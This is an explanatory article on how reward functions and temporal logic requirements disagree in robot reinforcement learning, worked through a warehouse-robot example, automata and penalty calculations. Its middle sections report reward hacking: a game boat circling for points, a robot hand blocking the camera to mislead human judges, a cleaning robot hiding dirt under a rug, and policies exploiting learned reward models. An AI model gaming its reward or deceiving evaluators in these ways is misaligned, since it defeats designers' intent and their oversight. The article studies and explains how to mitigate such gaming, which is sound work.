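# Reward functions and temporal logic requirements in robot control: where they disagree and how they are reconciled

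## What do a reward function and a temporal requirement each tell a robot?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine, such as a robot, by trial and error. The robot receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic in 1977 as a language for stating how a computer program must behave throughout its execution, and roboticists later adopted it for requirements such as "never enter this area". A designer can describe a robot's task with a reward function, a temporal logic formula, or both. A reward function assigns a number to each step, while a formula is true or false of a complete course of behaviour, and a robot can earn a high total reward while violating the formula.

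### A warehouse robot with three routes

In this example, a robot carries boxes one at a time from warehouse shelves to a packing station. It earns a reward of 1 for each delivery and nothing for anything else. Part of the floor is a forbidden zone, such as an aisle where people work. Three routes connect the shelves and the station. The step counts below are for the full round trip, so a robot on the clear route makes one delivery every 10 steps.

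| Route | Steps per delivery | Relation to the forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear route | 10 | Stays well away from it |
| Through route | 6 | Crosses it on every trip |
| Edge route | 7 | Runs beside it; on each trip the robot slips in with a small probability p |

The warehouse owner also imposes two requirements. The robot must always stay outside the zone, and it must keep returning to the charger. The charger is off all three routes, and the robot earns no reward for visiting it. The reward doesn't depend on the zone either, and neither requirement concerns deliveries.

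### States, policies and return

Engineers usually model such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states) and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In the warehouse, a state could record which floor cell the robot occupies and whether it is carrying a box, and the actions could be moves to neighbouring cells. On the edge route, the action "forward" mostly takes the robot to the next cell along the edge and occasionally into the zone. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

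In reinforcement learning, the robot is not given the probabilities in advance. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on learning from logical requirements, describes the usual assumption that the learning algorithm has only the states, the actions and a simulator. The simulator, which may be the physical robot itself, can return the system to a starting state, or take an action and draw the next state at random according to the hidden probabilities.

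A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's actions. The simplest policies use only the current state, and the choice may be random among several actions. More general policies use the whole history. A run is the sequence of states and actions that results when the robot follows its policy. Because the environment involves chance, one policy can produce many runs.

The reward function attaches a number to each step, usually on the basis of the current state and action alone. The return of a run is the total of these numbers, and in most of the literature it is a discounted total:

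return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot keeps to the clear route without ever recharging. Its first delivery is 10 steps ahead, and the others follow at 10-step intervals. The first contributes 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, the second contributes about 0.82, and the infinite series sums to about 9.46. A delivery 500 steps ahead contributes less than 0.01.

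Discounting keeps the sum finite for a robot that runs forever, and it also makes the learning problem easier. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's expected discounted return only a little, and that algorithms can find near-optimal policies from a finite number of samples. With a fixed horizon of H steps, the return can instead be the total of the first H rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, also defines a limit-average version, the average reward per step as the run grows longer, which is 0.1 for the clear route. Under any of these definitions, the robot's objective is an expected value, the average over all the runs its policy might produce, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest average.

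### Linear temporal logic

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from atomic propositions, which are plain facts that hold or fail at each moment. The warehouse needs two of them, *zone* ("the robot is in the forbidden zone") and *charger* ("the robot is at the charger"). A labelling function lists, for every state of the MDP, the propositions that hold there. As the robot moves, its run thus produces a sequence of labels, and LTL formulas are true or false of such sequences. The logic has the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (⇒), plus four temporal operators:

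- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators, because "eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ".

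Most of the expressive power comes from nesting. GF φ states that at every point of the run φ still lies ahead (or holds now), so φ recurs without end. FG φ states that from some point on φ holds for good. G(φ ⇒ F ψ) is a pattern for requests and responses: whenever φ happens, ψ must follow. In this notation the two warehouse requirements become

G ¬zone ∧ GF charger.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives a richer example, in which a robot must survey a kitchen periodically, go to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, recharge periodically, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. The order of symbols matters in such formulas. G ¬epoxy requires the robot to stay off the floor always, whereas ¬G epoxy requires only that it be off the floor at some point. The paper's formula contains ¬G epoxy, although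 the sentence explaining it describes the stricter condition.

### Time windows in signal temporal logic

LTL's operators don't set time limits. GF charger is true of a robot that recharges every 50 steps, and also of one that leaves ever longer gaps between visits, as long as it always returns. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds a time window to the operators. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026), which applies STL to robot constraints, F[a,b] φ evaluated at time t requires φ to hold at least once between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ requires φ throughout that interval. The until operator also takes a window.

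STL also differs from LTL in that its basic facts are inequalities over real-valued signals, such as position, speed or battery level. For example, "at the charger" might become "the distance to the charger is at most 0.5 metres". The signal values can also be used to compute a formula's robustness, the margin by which a run meets or misses it. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 for continuous signals, but a discrete-time version suits a robot that acts in steps. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into STL, uses a discrete-time version in which the bounds of each window are whole numbers. If F≤90 means "eventually, within a window from 0 to 90 steps", then "recharge within every 90 steps" is written G F≤90 charger.

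### Safety and liveness

A safety requirement, such as G ¬zone, states that something bad never happens. Once the robot is in the zone, it has broken the requirement, whatever it does later. A finite stretch of behaviour is therefore enough to prove a violation, but not to prove that the robot will stay out of the zone for ever.

A liveness requirement states that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening, as in GF charger. Here an observer can never prove a violation by watching. A robot that has not recharged for 10,000 steps may still do so at step 10,001 and continue correctly from then on. (A real battery would be flat by then, but that is a fact about the battery, and the formula leaves it out.)

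Adding a deadline to the liveness requirement GF charger turns it into a safety requirement. G F≤90 charger is a safety requirement because 91 consecutive steps away from the charger are enough to prove that the robot has broken it. Engineers often have a bounded requirement like this in mind when they write the unbounded one.

Real specifications tend to mix safety and liveness requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The conference-room condition is a safety requirement, and the other two are liveness requirements. One visit to the break room satisfies that requirement permanently, but the robot must keep returning to the offices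 however many times it has already visited them.

### Satisfaction probability

A single run either satisfies a formula or does not. A policy can produce many different runs, so the natural measure for a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run it produces meets the requirement. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the run satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. Like expected return, it is an average over runs, but each complete run contributes one yes-or-no result instead of a total of rewards from separate steps.

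A robot satisfies G ¬zone with probability 1 if it always takes the clear route and with probability 0 if it always takes the through route. On the edge route, if slips on different trips are independent, the robot stays out of the zone for n trips with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, that is about 0.90 after 100 trips and about 0.37 after 1,000. For any p above zero, this probability tends to zero as n grows, so a robot that uses the edge route forever has satisfaction probability 0, the same as one that drives straight through the zone. A robot that uses the edge route for its first 100 trips and the clear route from then on has a satisfaction probability of about 0.90.

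The edge route and the through route get the same score, even though one robot enters the zone about once in a thousand trips and the other on every trip. This is because the requirement uses "always" and the run is endless. If the requirement covered only one shift of 100 trips, the edge route would score 0.90 and the through route 0.

### From a formula to an automaton

To act on a requirement such as "visit A, then B, never C", a robot has to keep track of how far it has got. Suppose A is a shelf, B is the packing station, C is the forbidden zone, and no two of them overlap. As a formula the errand is

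F(A ∧ X F B) ∧ G ¬C.

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses a formula of the same shape, with three places to visit and one to avoid.

Software can translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that changes state according to the labels it receives. The automaton for this errand needs four states and starts in q₀:

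| Automaton state | What it records | At A | At B | At C | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | A not yet visited | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁ | A visited, B still to come | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂ (accepting) | A and then B visited | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃ | C entered | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

A robot that goes to B first makes no progress, since the automaton stays in q₀. If the robot enters C, the automaton moves to q₃ and cannot leave. This is true even in q₂, when the errand is done, because the requirement forbids entering C at any time.

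An endless run also needs a rule for what counts as success. Under the usual rule, the Büchi condition, the automaton accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For this errand, that means reaching q₂ and staying there, but the condition matters more for recurring tasks. Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state automaton for "visit both offices again and again". Visiting the first office and then the second moves the automaton through a cycle back to its accepting state. A robot that stops after ten rounds has passed through that state only finitely many times, so its run fails. The automaton for the warehouse requirements is similar, with one accepting state for "at the charger now", another state for "away from the charger", and a trap for the zone.

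Some formulas, such as FG φ ("from some point on, φ always holds"), cannot be translated into a deterministic Büchi automaton, because the right moment to start checking φ depends on what happens later. Researchers often use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead, which confines the nondeterministic choices to special jumps, and they let the policy decide when to take one. Size is another difficulty. Tumova and colleagues note that a Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than its formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller, and that the deterministic automata some formulas need in uncertain environments can be double-exponential in size.

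### The product MDP

The last step joins the automaton to the model of the robot. A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q a state of the automaton. When the robot takes an action, s changes to a new state s′ with the same probability as before, and q changes to whatever the automaton's table gives for the label of s′. In symbols, with L(s′) for that label and δ for the table,

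P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

On a floor of 100 cells, the four-state automaton above gives at most 400 pairs of cell and automaton state. The pairs add only a record of progress and don't change what the robot can physically do.

That record matters because the best action can depend on the past. In a corridor cell halfway between A and B, the robot should turn towards A if it has not yet been there, and carry on to B if it has. A policy that depends only on the cell cannot distinguish these cases. In the product they are separate states, (cell, q₀) and (cell, q₁), and the policy can assign an action to each. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a reward that depends only on the current state and action also cannot express "go to a target and then come back", because the reward for a step would have to depend on which leg of the trip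 the robot is on. Reward machines, which are automata that carry rewards, grew out of this problem.

Most methods for learning from LTL formulas train a policy in a product MDP, according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). These methods need not build the full product MDP. Cloete and colleagues update the automaton's state as the robot moves and give the policy the current pair of robot and automaton states. Brozovich and colleagues use no automaton. They train a neural network to predict, from the history of a run so far, the probability that the robot will satisfy the requirement, and give the policy the network's internal features in place of the automaton state q. They prove that the features carry the same information as q if the predictions are accurate enough and if, for a given robot state, different automaton states always have clearly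 different probabilities of success. The second condition is restrictive because two stages of a task can have the same probability of success.

### Adding up rewards, judging whole runs

Two runs of 1,000 deliveries on the edge route are identical, except that in the second the robot briefly enters the zone on trip 400 without losing time. Both runs have the same return because the reward depends only on deliveries. The first run has so far met the requirement "always outside the zone". The second violated it on trip 400, and staying outside for the remaining 600 trips cannot change that.

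The designer could also give a negative reward for each step inside the zone. The two returns would then differ, but each would still be a sum, so a few extra deliveries could make up for time spent in the zone. Under an "always" requirement, any entry is a violation regardless of how many deliveries the robot makes, and one brief entry is as much a violation as a thousand long ones. This strictness seems right for an aisle full of people but rather severe for a patch of floor that the owner would prefer to keep clean.

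A formula alone also leaves much of the robot's behavior unspecified. A robot that drives to the charger by a path that avoids the zone and parks there forever satisfies G ¬zone ∧ GF charger with probability 1, even though it never delivers a box. Adding "deliver again and again" to the formula would rule out this robot, but it would not distinguish one that delivers every 10 steps from one that delivers every 10,000.

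Engineers therefore use both, with the formula defining which behaviour is acceptable and the reward ranking the acceptable behaviours. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022) argue for this division in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, using costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Real tasks have some objectives that are required and others that are only desirable, and a designer who combines them all into one number loses that distinction. If the formula specifies the task, the cost can be something simple, such as time or energy, and only has to pick the best policy among those that satisfy the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that, in practice, a hand-made reward function has to both define the task and guide the robot towards learning it, and changes that help the robot learn can distort the definition of the task.

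This combination predates the current wave of robot learning. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) reported, to its authors' knowledge, the first attempt to compute an optimal policy for an MDP while satisfying a temporal logic formula. Earlier methods had only maximised the probability of satisfying the formula. The 2011 method also minimised the expected cost between consecutive occurrences of a chosen event. In the warehouse, that cost could be the number of steps between deliveries.

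## When does the highest reward come from breaking the requirement?

The warehouse robot is rewarded only for deliveries. It receives an average reward of 1/6 per step on the through route, compared with 1/7 on the edge route and 1/10 on the clear route. Discounting doesn't change the order. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 16.1, 13.7 and 9.5. The best policy under this reward crosses the forbidden zone on every trip. It also never visits the charger, because the detour would delay the next delivery.

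This outcome depends on the floor plan as well as the reward. If the clear route took five steps, the same reward would keep the robot out of the zone, and the owner might never notice that the reward omits the zone. The conflict appears only when the robot can get more reward by breaking the requirement than by keeping it. That can happen when the reward omits the requirement, penalizes violations too lightly, or is based on a measurable stand-in that the robot can produce while defeating the designer's purpose.

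### Conflicts by type of requirement

Suppose the warehouse owner adds two more requirements. The robot must visit a service bay at least once, and it must take its first box past a scanner before it reaches the packing station. The service bay and the scanner are both off the delivery routes. Under the delivery-only reward, the robot breaks each type of requirement in a different way.

| Requirement | What affects the reward | What doesn't affect it | Behaviour that earns most |
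|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid: G ¬zone | Length of each trip | Entering the zone | Drive through the zone |
| Eventually reach: F service | Time lost on the detour | The visit itself | Never go |
| Within a deadline: G F≤90 charger | Time lost on each detour | Length of the gaps between visits | Never recharge |
| Again and again: GF charger | Time lost on each detour | Whether the visits continue | Never recharge |
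| A before B: ¬station U scanner | Arrival at the station | Whether the scan came first | Skip the scanner |

A designer who notices the problem will usually add a term to the reward. For "always avoid", the obvious term is a penalty for each entry into the forbidden region, and whether it works depends on how much reward the shortcut brings. The reward is harder to fix for the other types of requirement.

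For an "eventually reach" requirement, designers often reward progress towards the goal, because a robot that explores at random may hardly ever reach it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common loophole in which the robot moves in circles, collects the progress reward on each lap and never reaches the goal. The best-known example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes in a catalogue of unexpected AI behaviour. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

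Measuring progress as the fraction of the route covered rules out circling, but it can still disagree with the requirement. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting out. Both earn 0.5 per trip on average, although the first car never satisfies "eventually reach the destination" and the second satisfies it half the time.

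A deadline is difficult to express as a fixed reward. Suppose the robot uses the clear route, each recharge takes 8 steps including travel, and the owner adds a bonus b for each recharge. Recharging then earns b/8 per step and delivering earns 1/10. If b is below 0.8, the robot maximizes its reward by never recharging, and if b is above 0.8, by recharging constantly and delivering nothing. No value of b expresses the requirement to recharge "at least once every 90 steps", because the bonus doesn't depend on the time since the last recharge.

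Discounting adds a further difficulty when the robot must do something again and again, as in GF charger. At γ = 0.99, a robot that recharges regularly for 1,000 steps and then stops for good violates this requirement, but its return is almost the same as if it had continued. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an invented but plausible example of a drone that earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

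Whether the robot has satisfied "A before B" depends on what happened earlier, and a reward based only on the current state can't reflect that. The designer could add a separate reward for the scan, but then the robot might scan the same box over and over.

### Left out, underpriced or replaced by a stand-in

An omission can be hard to spot even in a reward with many terms. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough terrain. Bora had removed the penalty on twisting the waist because the reward's settings came from a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit in every time step. Without a term for the waist, small side effects on balance or speed determined its position, and if they all favour the same direction, only the joint's mechanical stop halts the twist. The policy's logged results looked better than those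 of a corrected policy, with a mean reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8 percent of cases against 5.3 percent, although the rewards aren't strictly comparable if the corrected version includes an extra term. Bora tested only one simulated robot, but the mechanism would apply to any joint that a designer leaves out of the reward.

Sometimes the reward omits a requirement that another part of the simulation enforces. Simulated walking tasks usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. This rule is mainly meant to save computing time, but it also enforces the requirement to stay upright. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed it while searching for varied ways of walking, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

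One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, penalises collisions too lightly. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The same reward deducts up to 2 for leaving the lane or driving onto the pavement.

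The shape of a penalty can also make it too weak for small violations. Bora rewarded the humanoid for matching a commanded speed v₀ with the term exp(−(v − v₀)²/σ²), a common choice. When the command is to stand still, v₀ is 0, and the term falls by only about v²/σ² for small speeds. With σ = 0.5, a robot creeping forward at 0.2 metres per second still receives 85 percent of the reward for standing still. The slope of the term at v = 0 is zero, so if a slight forward step makes balancing even slightly easier, the highest reward comes at a speed above zero. The trained robot did creep forward on every command to stand. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, which grows at a constant rate from zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

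The standard example of a reward that stands in for the requirement is an office-cleaning robot's reward for each piece of rubbish it picks up. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use it to show why a policy that maximises reward may fail the specification. In an office with five pieces of rubbish, a robot that picks up each piece once earns 5 in total. The designer wanted a clean office, but the reward counts pickups, so a robot that keeps dropping a piece and picking it up again can earn more for as long as it runs.

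Temporal logic can express the difference exactly. The designer wants FG clean, meaning that from some point on the office stays clean. A robot that repeatedly drops a piece of trash and picks it up violates this formula, but it satisfies GF clean, which requires only that the office be clean infinitely often. A designer who wrote GF clean by mistake would therefore create the same loophole as the reward.

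The designer could instead reward the robot for the state of the floor, but then a sensor has to measure it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated this case with a robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug, and the reward is the number of cells where the sensor detects no dirt. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 but had delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then trained a second robot with demonstrations of proper cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. It got the same sensor score but delivered two of the four units of dirt. Osei tested only one layout and built the loophole in deliberately, so the experiment shows how a robot can exploit the sensor,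 but not how often this happens.

A faulty sensor can accidentally make the reward differ from the intended task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulated a motion sensor fault in a legged robot. The fault added a large bonus to the reward whenever the robot moved fast and hit the ground hard enough. A standard learning algorithm trained with the bonus performed worse on the real task than one trained without it.

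Human judges can be misled in a similar way. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to help the judges see depth.

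### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

The most systematic evidence on penalties that are too small comes from a 2021 audit by Knox and colleagues. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions.

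They applied eight checks. Four of them expose definite faults:

- The reward encourages particular driving habits instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
- It ranks two drives in an order that people would reject.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It contains a loophole that trained policies exploit.

The other four are warning signs, namely missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

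At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

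Knox and colleagues compared three imaginary drives to test how the rewards order outcomes. The car arrives safely in the first, stays parked in the second, and drives well until it crashes halfway in the third. Presumably everyone would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last. Knox and colleagues could calculate undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. CARLA's reward, for example, gives 1,003 for arriving on a one-kilometre route, 501 for crashing and 0 for staying parked.

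All nine rewards rank arriving above crashing, so a reward-maximising policy gains nothing by crashing if the car can always arrive safely. But seven of them rank even a certain crash halfway above not setting out. This fault matters when every available drive carries some risk, as in a snowstorm or with a half-trained policy.

Two rewards passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. They calculated the probability p of arriving at which a risky drive has the same expected return as staying parked:

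G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Here G is the return of each drive. If the true chance of arriving is higher than p, the reward favours driving.

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, gives −0.01 per 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

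- Arriving: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- Crashing halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1
- Staying put until the 20-second limit, or 100 steps: 100 × (−0.01) = −1

Substituting these into the equation gives −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving has the higher expected reward even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. At this value of p, the car completes p/(1 − p), or about 5.06, crossings per crash, plus half a crossing on the drive that ends in the crash. It therefore travels 5.56 crossings of 0.02 kilometres each, or about 0.11 kilometres, per crash.

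The time limit affects this result, because waiting lowers the reward. For intersections where the view is blocked, the limit was 60 seconds, so waiting until it expires lowers the reward by 3 instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, p falls to about 0.65, and crossing scores at least as well as waiting even with a crash every 47 metres. The reward function therefore allows more crashes where the driver can see less.

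Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. They used the age group with the fewest crashes per kilometre (50 to 60), the group with the most (16 to 17), and drunk drivers aged 16 to 17, whom they assumed to be 37 times as likely to crash as sober ones. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. The strictest, from a system called LeTS-Drive, broke even at 1.02 kilometres per crash. That is 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate, which implies that they crash roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. By the same estimate, the intersection reward broke even at about 18,000 times their crash rate.

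These comparisons are rough. Police reports miss many minor collisions, Knox and colleagues had to guess some route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. More importantly, Knox and colleagues tested the rewards, not the cars trained on them. A car may drive more safely than its reward requires, particularly if the designers kept adjusting the reward until they liked how the car drove.

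There is also an argument for keeping the crash penalty low early in training, when a car crashes often and a realistic penalty could teach it that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward would then represent the risk that people accept. This argument supports a temporarily low penalty, but several of the published rewards kept it low throughout.

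Later work has not replaced these manual checks with a reliable automatic test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and noted that some of the eight checks are impractical to apply by hand. Nobody can check every traffic situation to make sure that a reward never encourages bad driving.

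### Rewards that models learn or write

Since the audit, roboticists have increasingly used other AI models to provide the reward. Some use a reward model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and scores how well the robot has carried out the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot trains on such scores. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained some policies in simulation with a reward model called Robometer, and others with the simulator's own signal of whether the task was complete. They then ran the policies on a real Franka robot arm, with 120 trials per condition.

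| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, and opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer made the robot better at the task but almost tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures. The gap of 14.2 percentage points between Robometer and the true signal has a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain. The simulation, which had many more trials, showed the same pattern.

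This kind of training keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each run by exp(score/β), where β sets how close the two policies stay, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the runs it can replace. Most failed runs achieved little and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer scored higher because it looked like progress. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

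The usual checks did not detect this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85 percent of the time, but this fell to about 54 percent, little better than chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues also used their explanation to predict correctly, before training, which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would lead the robot to learn to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. To fix the problem, they scored each run on altered images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward.

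Other researchers ask a language model to write the reward as code. In Eureka, an influential example, the model proposes 16 reward functions at a time, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best ones using statistics about each part of the reward. *RDA* (2026) examined a task in which a humanoid had to push a package to a target. With both a human-written reward and Eureka's, the humanoid got the package to the target, but it kicked or threw the package instead of pushing it smoothly. Neither reward ruled this out, and Eureka had little chance of detecting it because it used only statistics, not observations of the robot's movements. RDA's system adds a visual check. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), it scored 0.70 for following instructions on a set of humanoid tasks, against 0.47 for Eureka. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned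 these scores, and it could also miss some failures.

The survey also describes a test in which a reward that Eureka had found in simulation produced a policy with a forward speed of zero on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The researchers had not asked the language model to consider safety or varied the simulator's physics during training, so the failure can't be attributed to the reward alone. An instruction to consider safety addresses a specific loophole, in which a simulated robot can raise its score by driving its motors harder than real hardware should.

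Language models can also write rewards that penalize breaking a requirement too heavily. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports a reward for humanoid walking, written by Anthropic's Claude, that multiplies the reward for forward speed by how upright and well aimed the robot is. It deducts 8 for ending the trial early, and up to 8 more for sinking too low. If the posture terms reach a maximum of 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 per step, and walking can add at most 3.5. Walking upright therefore earns the most, so the reward doesn't conflict with the task. But a robot that has not yet learned to walk must risk the large penalties to learn that walking earns more, and the paper suggests that it may never do so.

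## Is a large enough penalty a solution?

A designer who finds the warehouse robot driving through the forbidden zone can subtract a penalty c from its reward for each entry. If c is large enough, staying out earns more than going in. But how large c must be depends on probabilities and delays in the robot's environment that the designer may not know, and a penalty that large can make the task hard to learn.

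### The break-even penalty

On the through route, the robot makes one delivery and one entry every 6 steps, so it earns an average of (1 − c)/6 per step. On the clear route, it earns an average of 1/10 per step. The two averages are equal at c = 0.4, and if these were the only routes, any larger penalty would keep the robot out of the zone.

Deterring the robot from the edge route takes a larger penalty because the robot slips into the zone on only a fraction p of its trips. On this route it earns (1 − pc)/7 per step, which is more than the clear route's 1/10 when pc is below 0.3. At p = 0.001, the penalty must exceed 300. In 7,000 steps, a robot on the edge route makes 1,000 deliveries and enters the zone about once, while a robot on the clear route makes 700 deliveries. The penalty for that one entry has to outweigh the 300 extra deliveries.

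| Penalty c | Through route | Edge route (p = 0.001) | Clear route | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.100 | Through |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.143 | 0.100 | Edge |
| 1 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.100 | Edge |
| 100 | −16.5 | 0.129 | 0.100 | Edge |
| 400 | −66.5 | 0.086 | 0.100 | Clear |

With a penalty of 1, the robot stops driving through the zone and takes the edge route instead, but it will still enter the zone about once in every thousand trips. A designer may think the problem is solved because the robot no longer drives through the zone.

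No fixed penalty works for every slip probability p. The penalty has to exceed 0.3/p, which is 3,000 when p is 0.0001 and 30,000 when p is 0.00001. If p is above zero but too small for the chosen penalty, the edge route still earns the highest reward, even though using it forever is certain to break the requirement. This happens because the average reward changes smoothly as p approaches zero, while the satisfaction probability stays at 0 and jumps to 1 only when p is exactly zero.

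### Chance, delay and tolerated risk

The break-even penalty in the warehouse is the reward a violation can gain divided by how much the violation raises the chance of entering the zone. Published results on penalties have the same form.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, studied tasks that end when the robot reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible, which may still be above zero. Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest average time that a policy can take to reach an ending, among policies that are sure to reach one. The controllability C measures how much the robot's choices matter. For each pair of policies, it takes the state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.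 If rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, a penalty is large enough when it exceeds

(Rmax − Rmin) · D / C.

The numerator is an upper bound on the reward the robot could gain by being unsafe, and C corresponds to p in the warehouse. As random slips come to matter more than the robot's choices, C approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit. The formula's penalty is sufficient, but sometimes much larger than necessary. A robot needs no penalty if the safe route already earns the most, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they state that no smaller penalty would work, whatever the task's rewards.

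Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the penalty approach in a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without falling into lava. Their algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest returns the robot has learned to expect. When they raised the probability that a random action would replace the robot's chosen one from 0 to 0.5, the algorithm settled on larger penalties. The robot also fell in more often, because it started next to the lava and no policy could prevent every slip. When they set the penalty by hand, small values produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. On a harder simulated navigation task, the robot collided far less often with their algorithm than with methods that limit expected cost, but it also earned less task reward.

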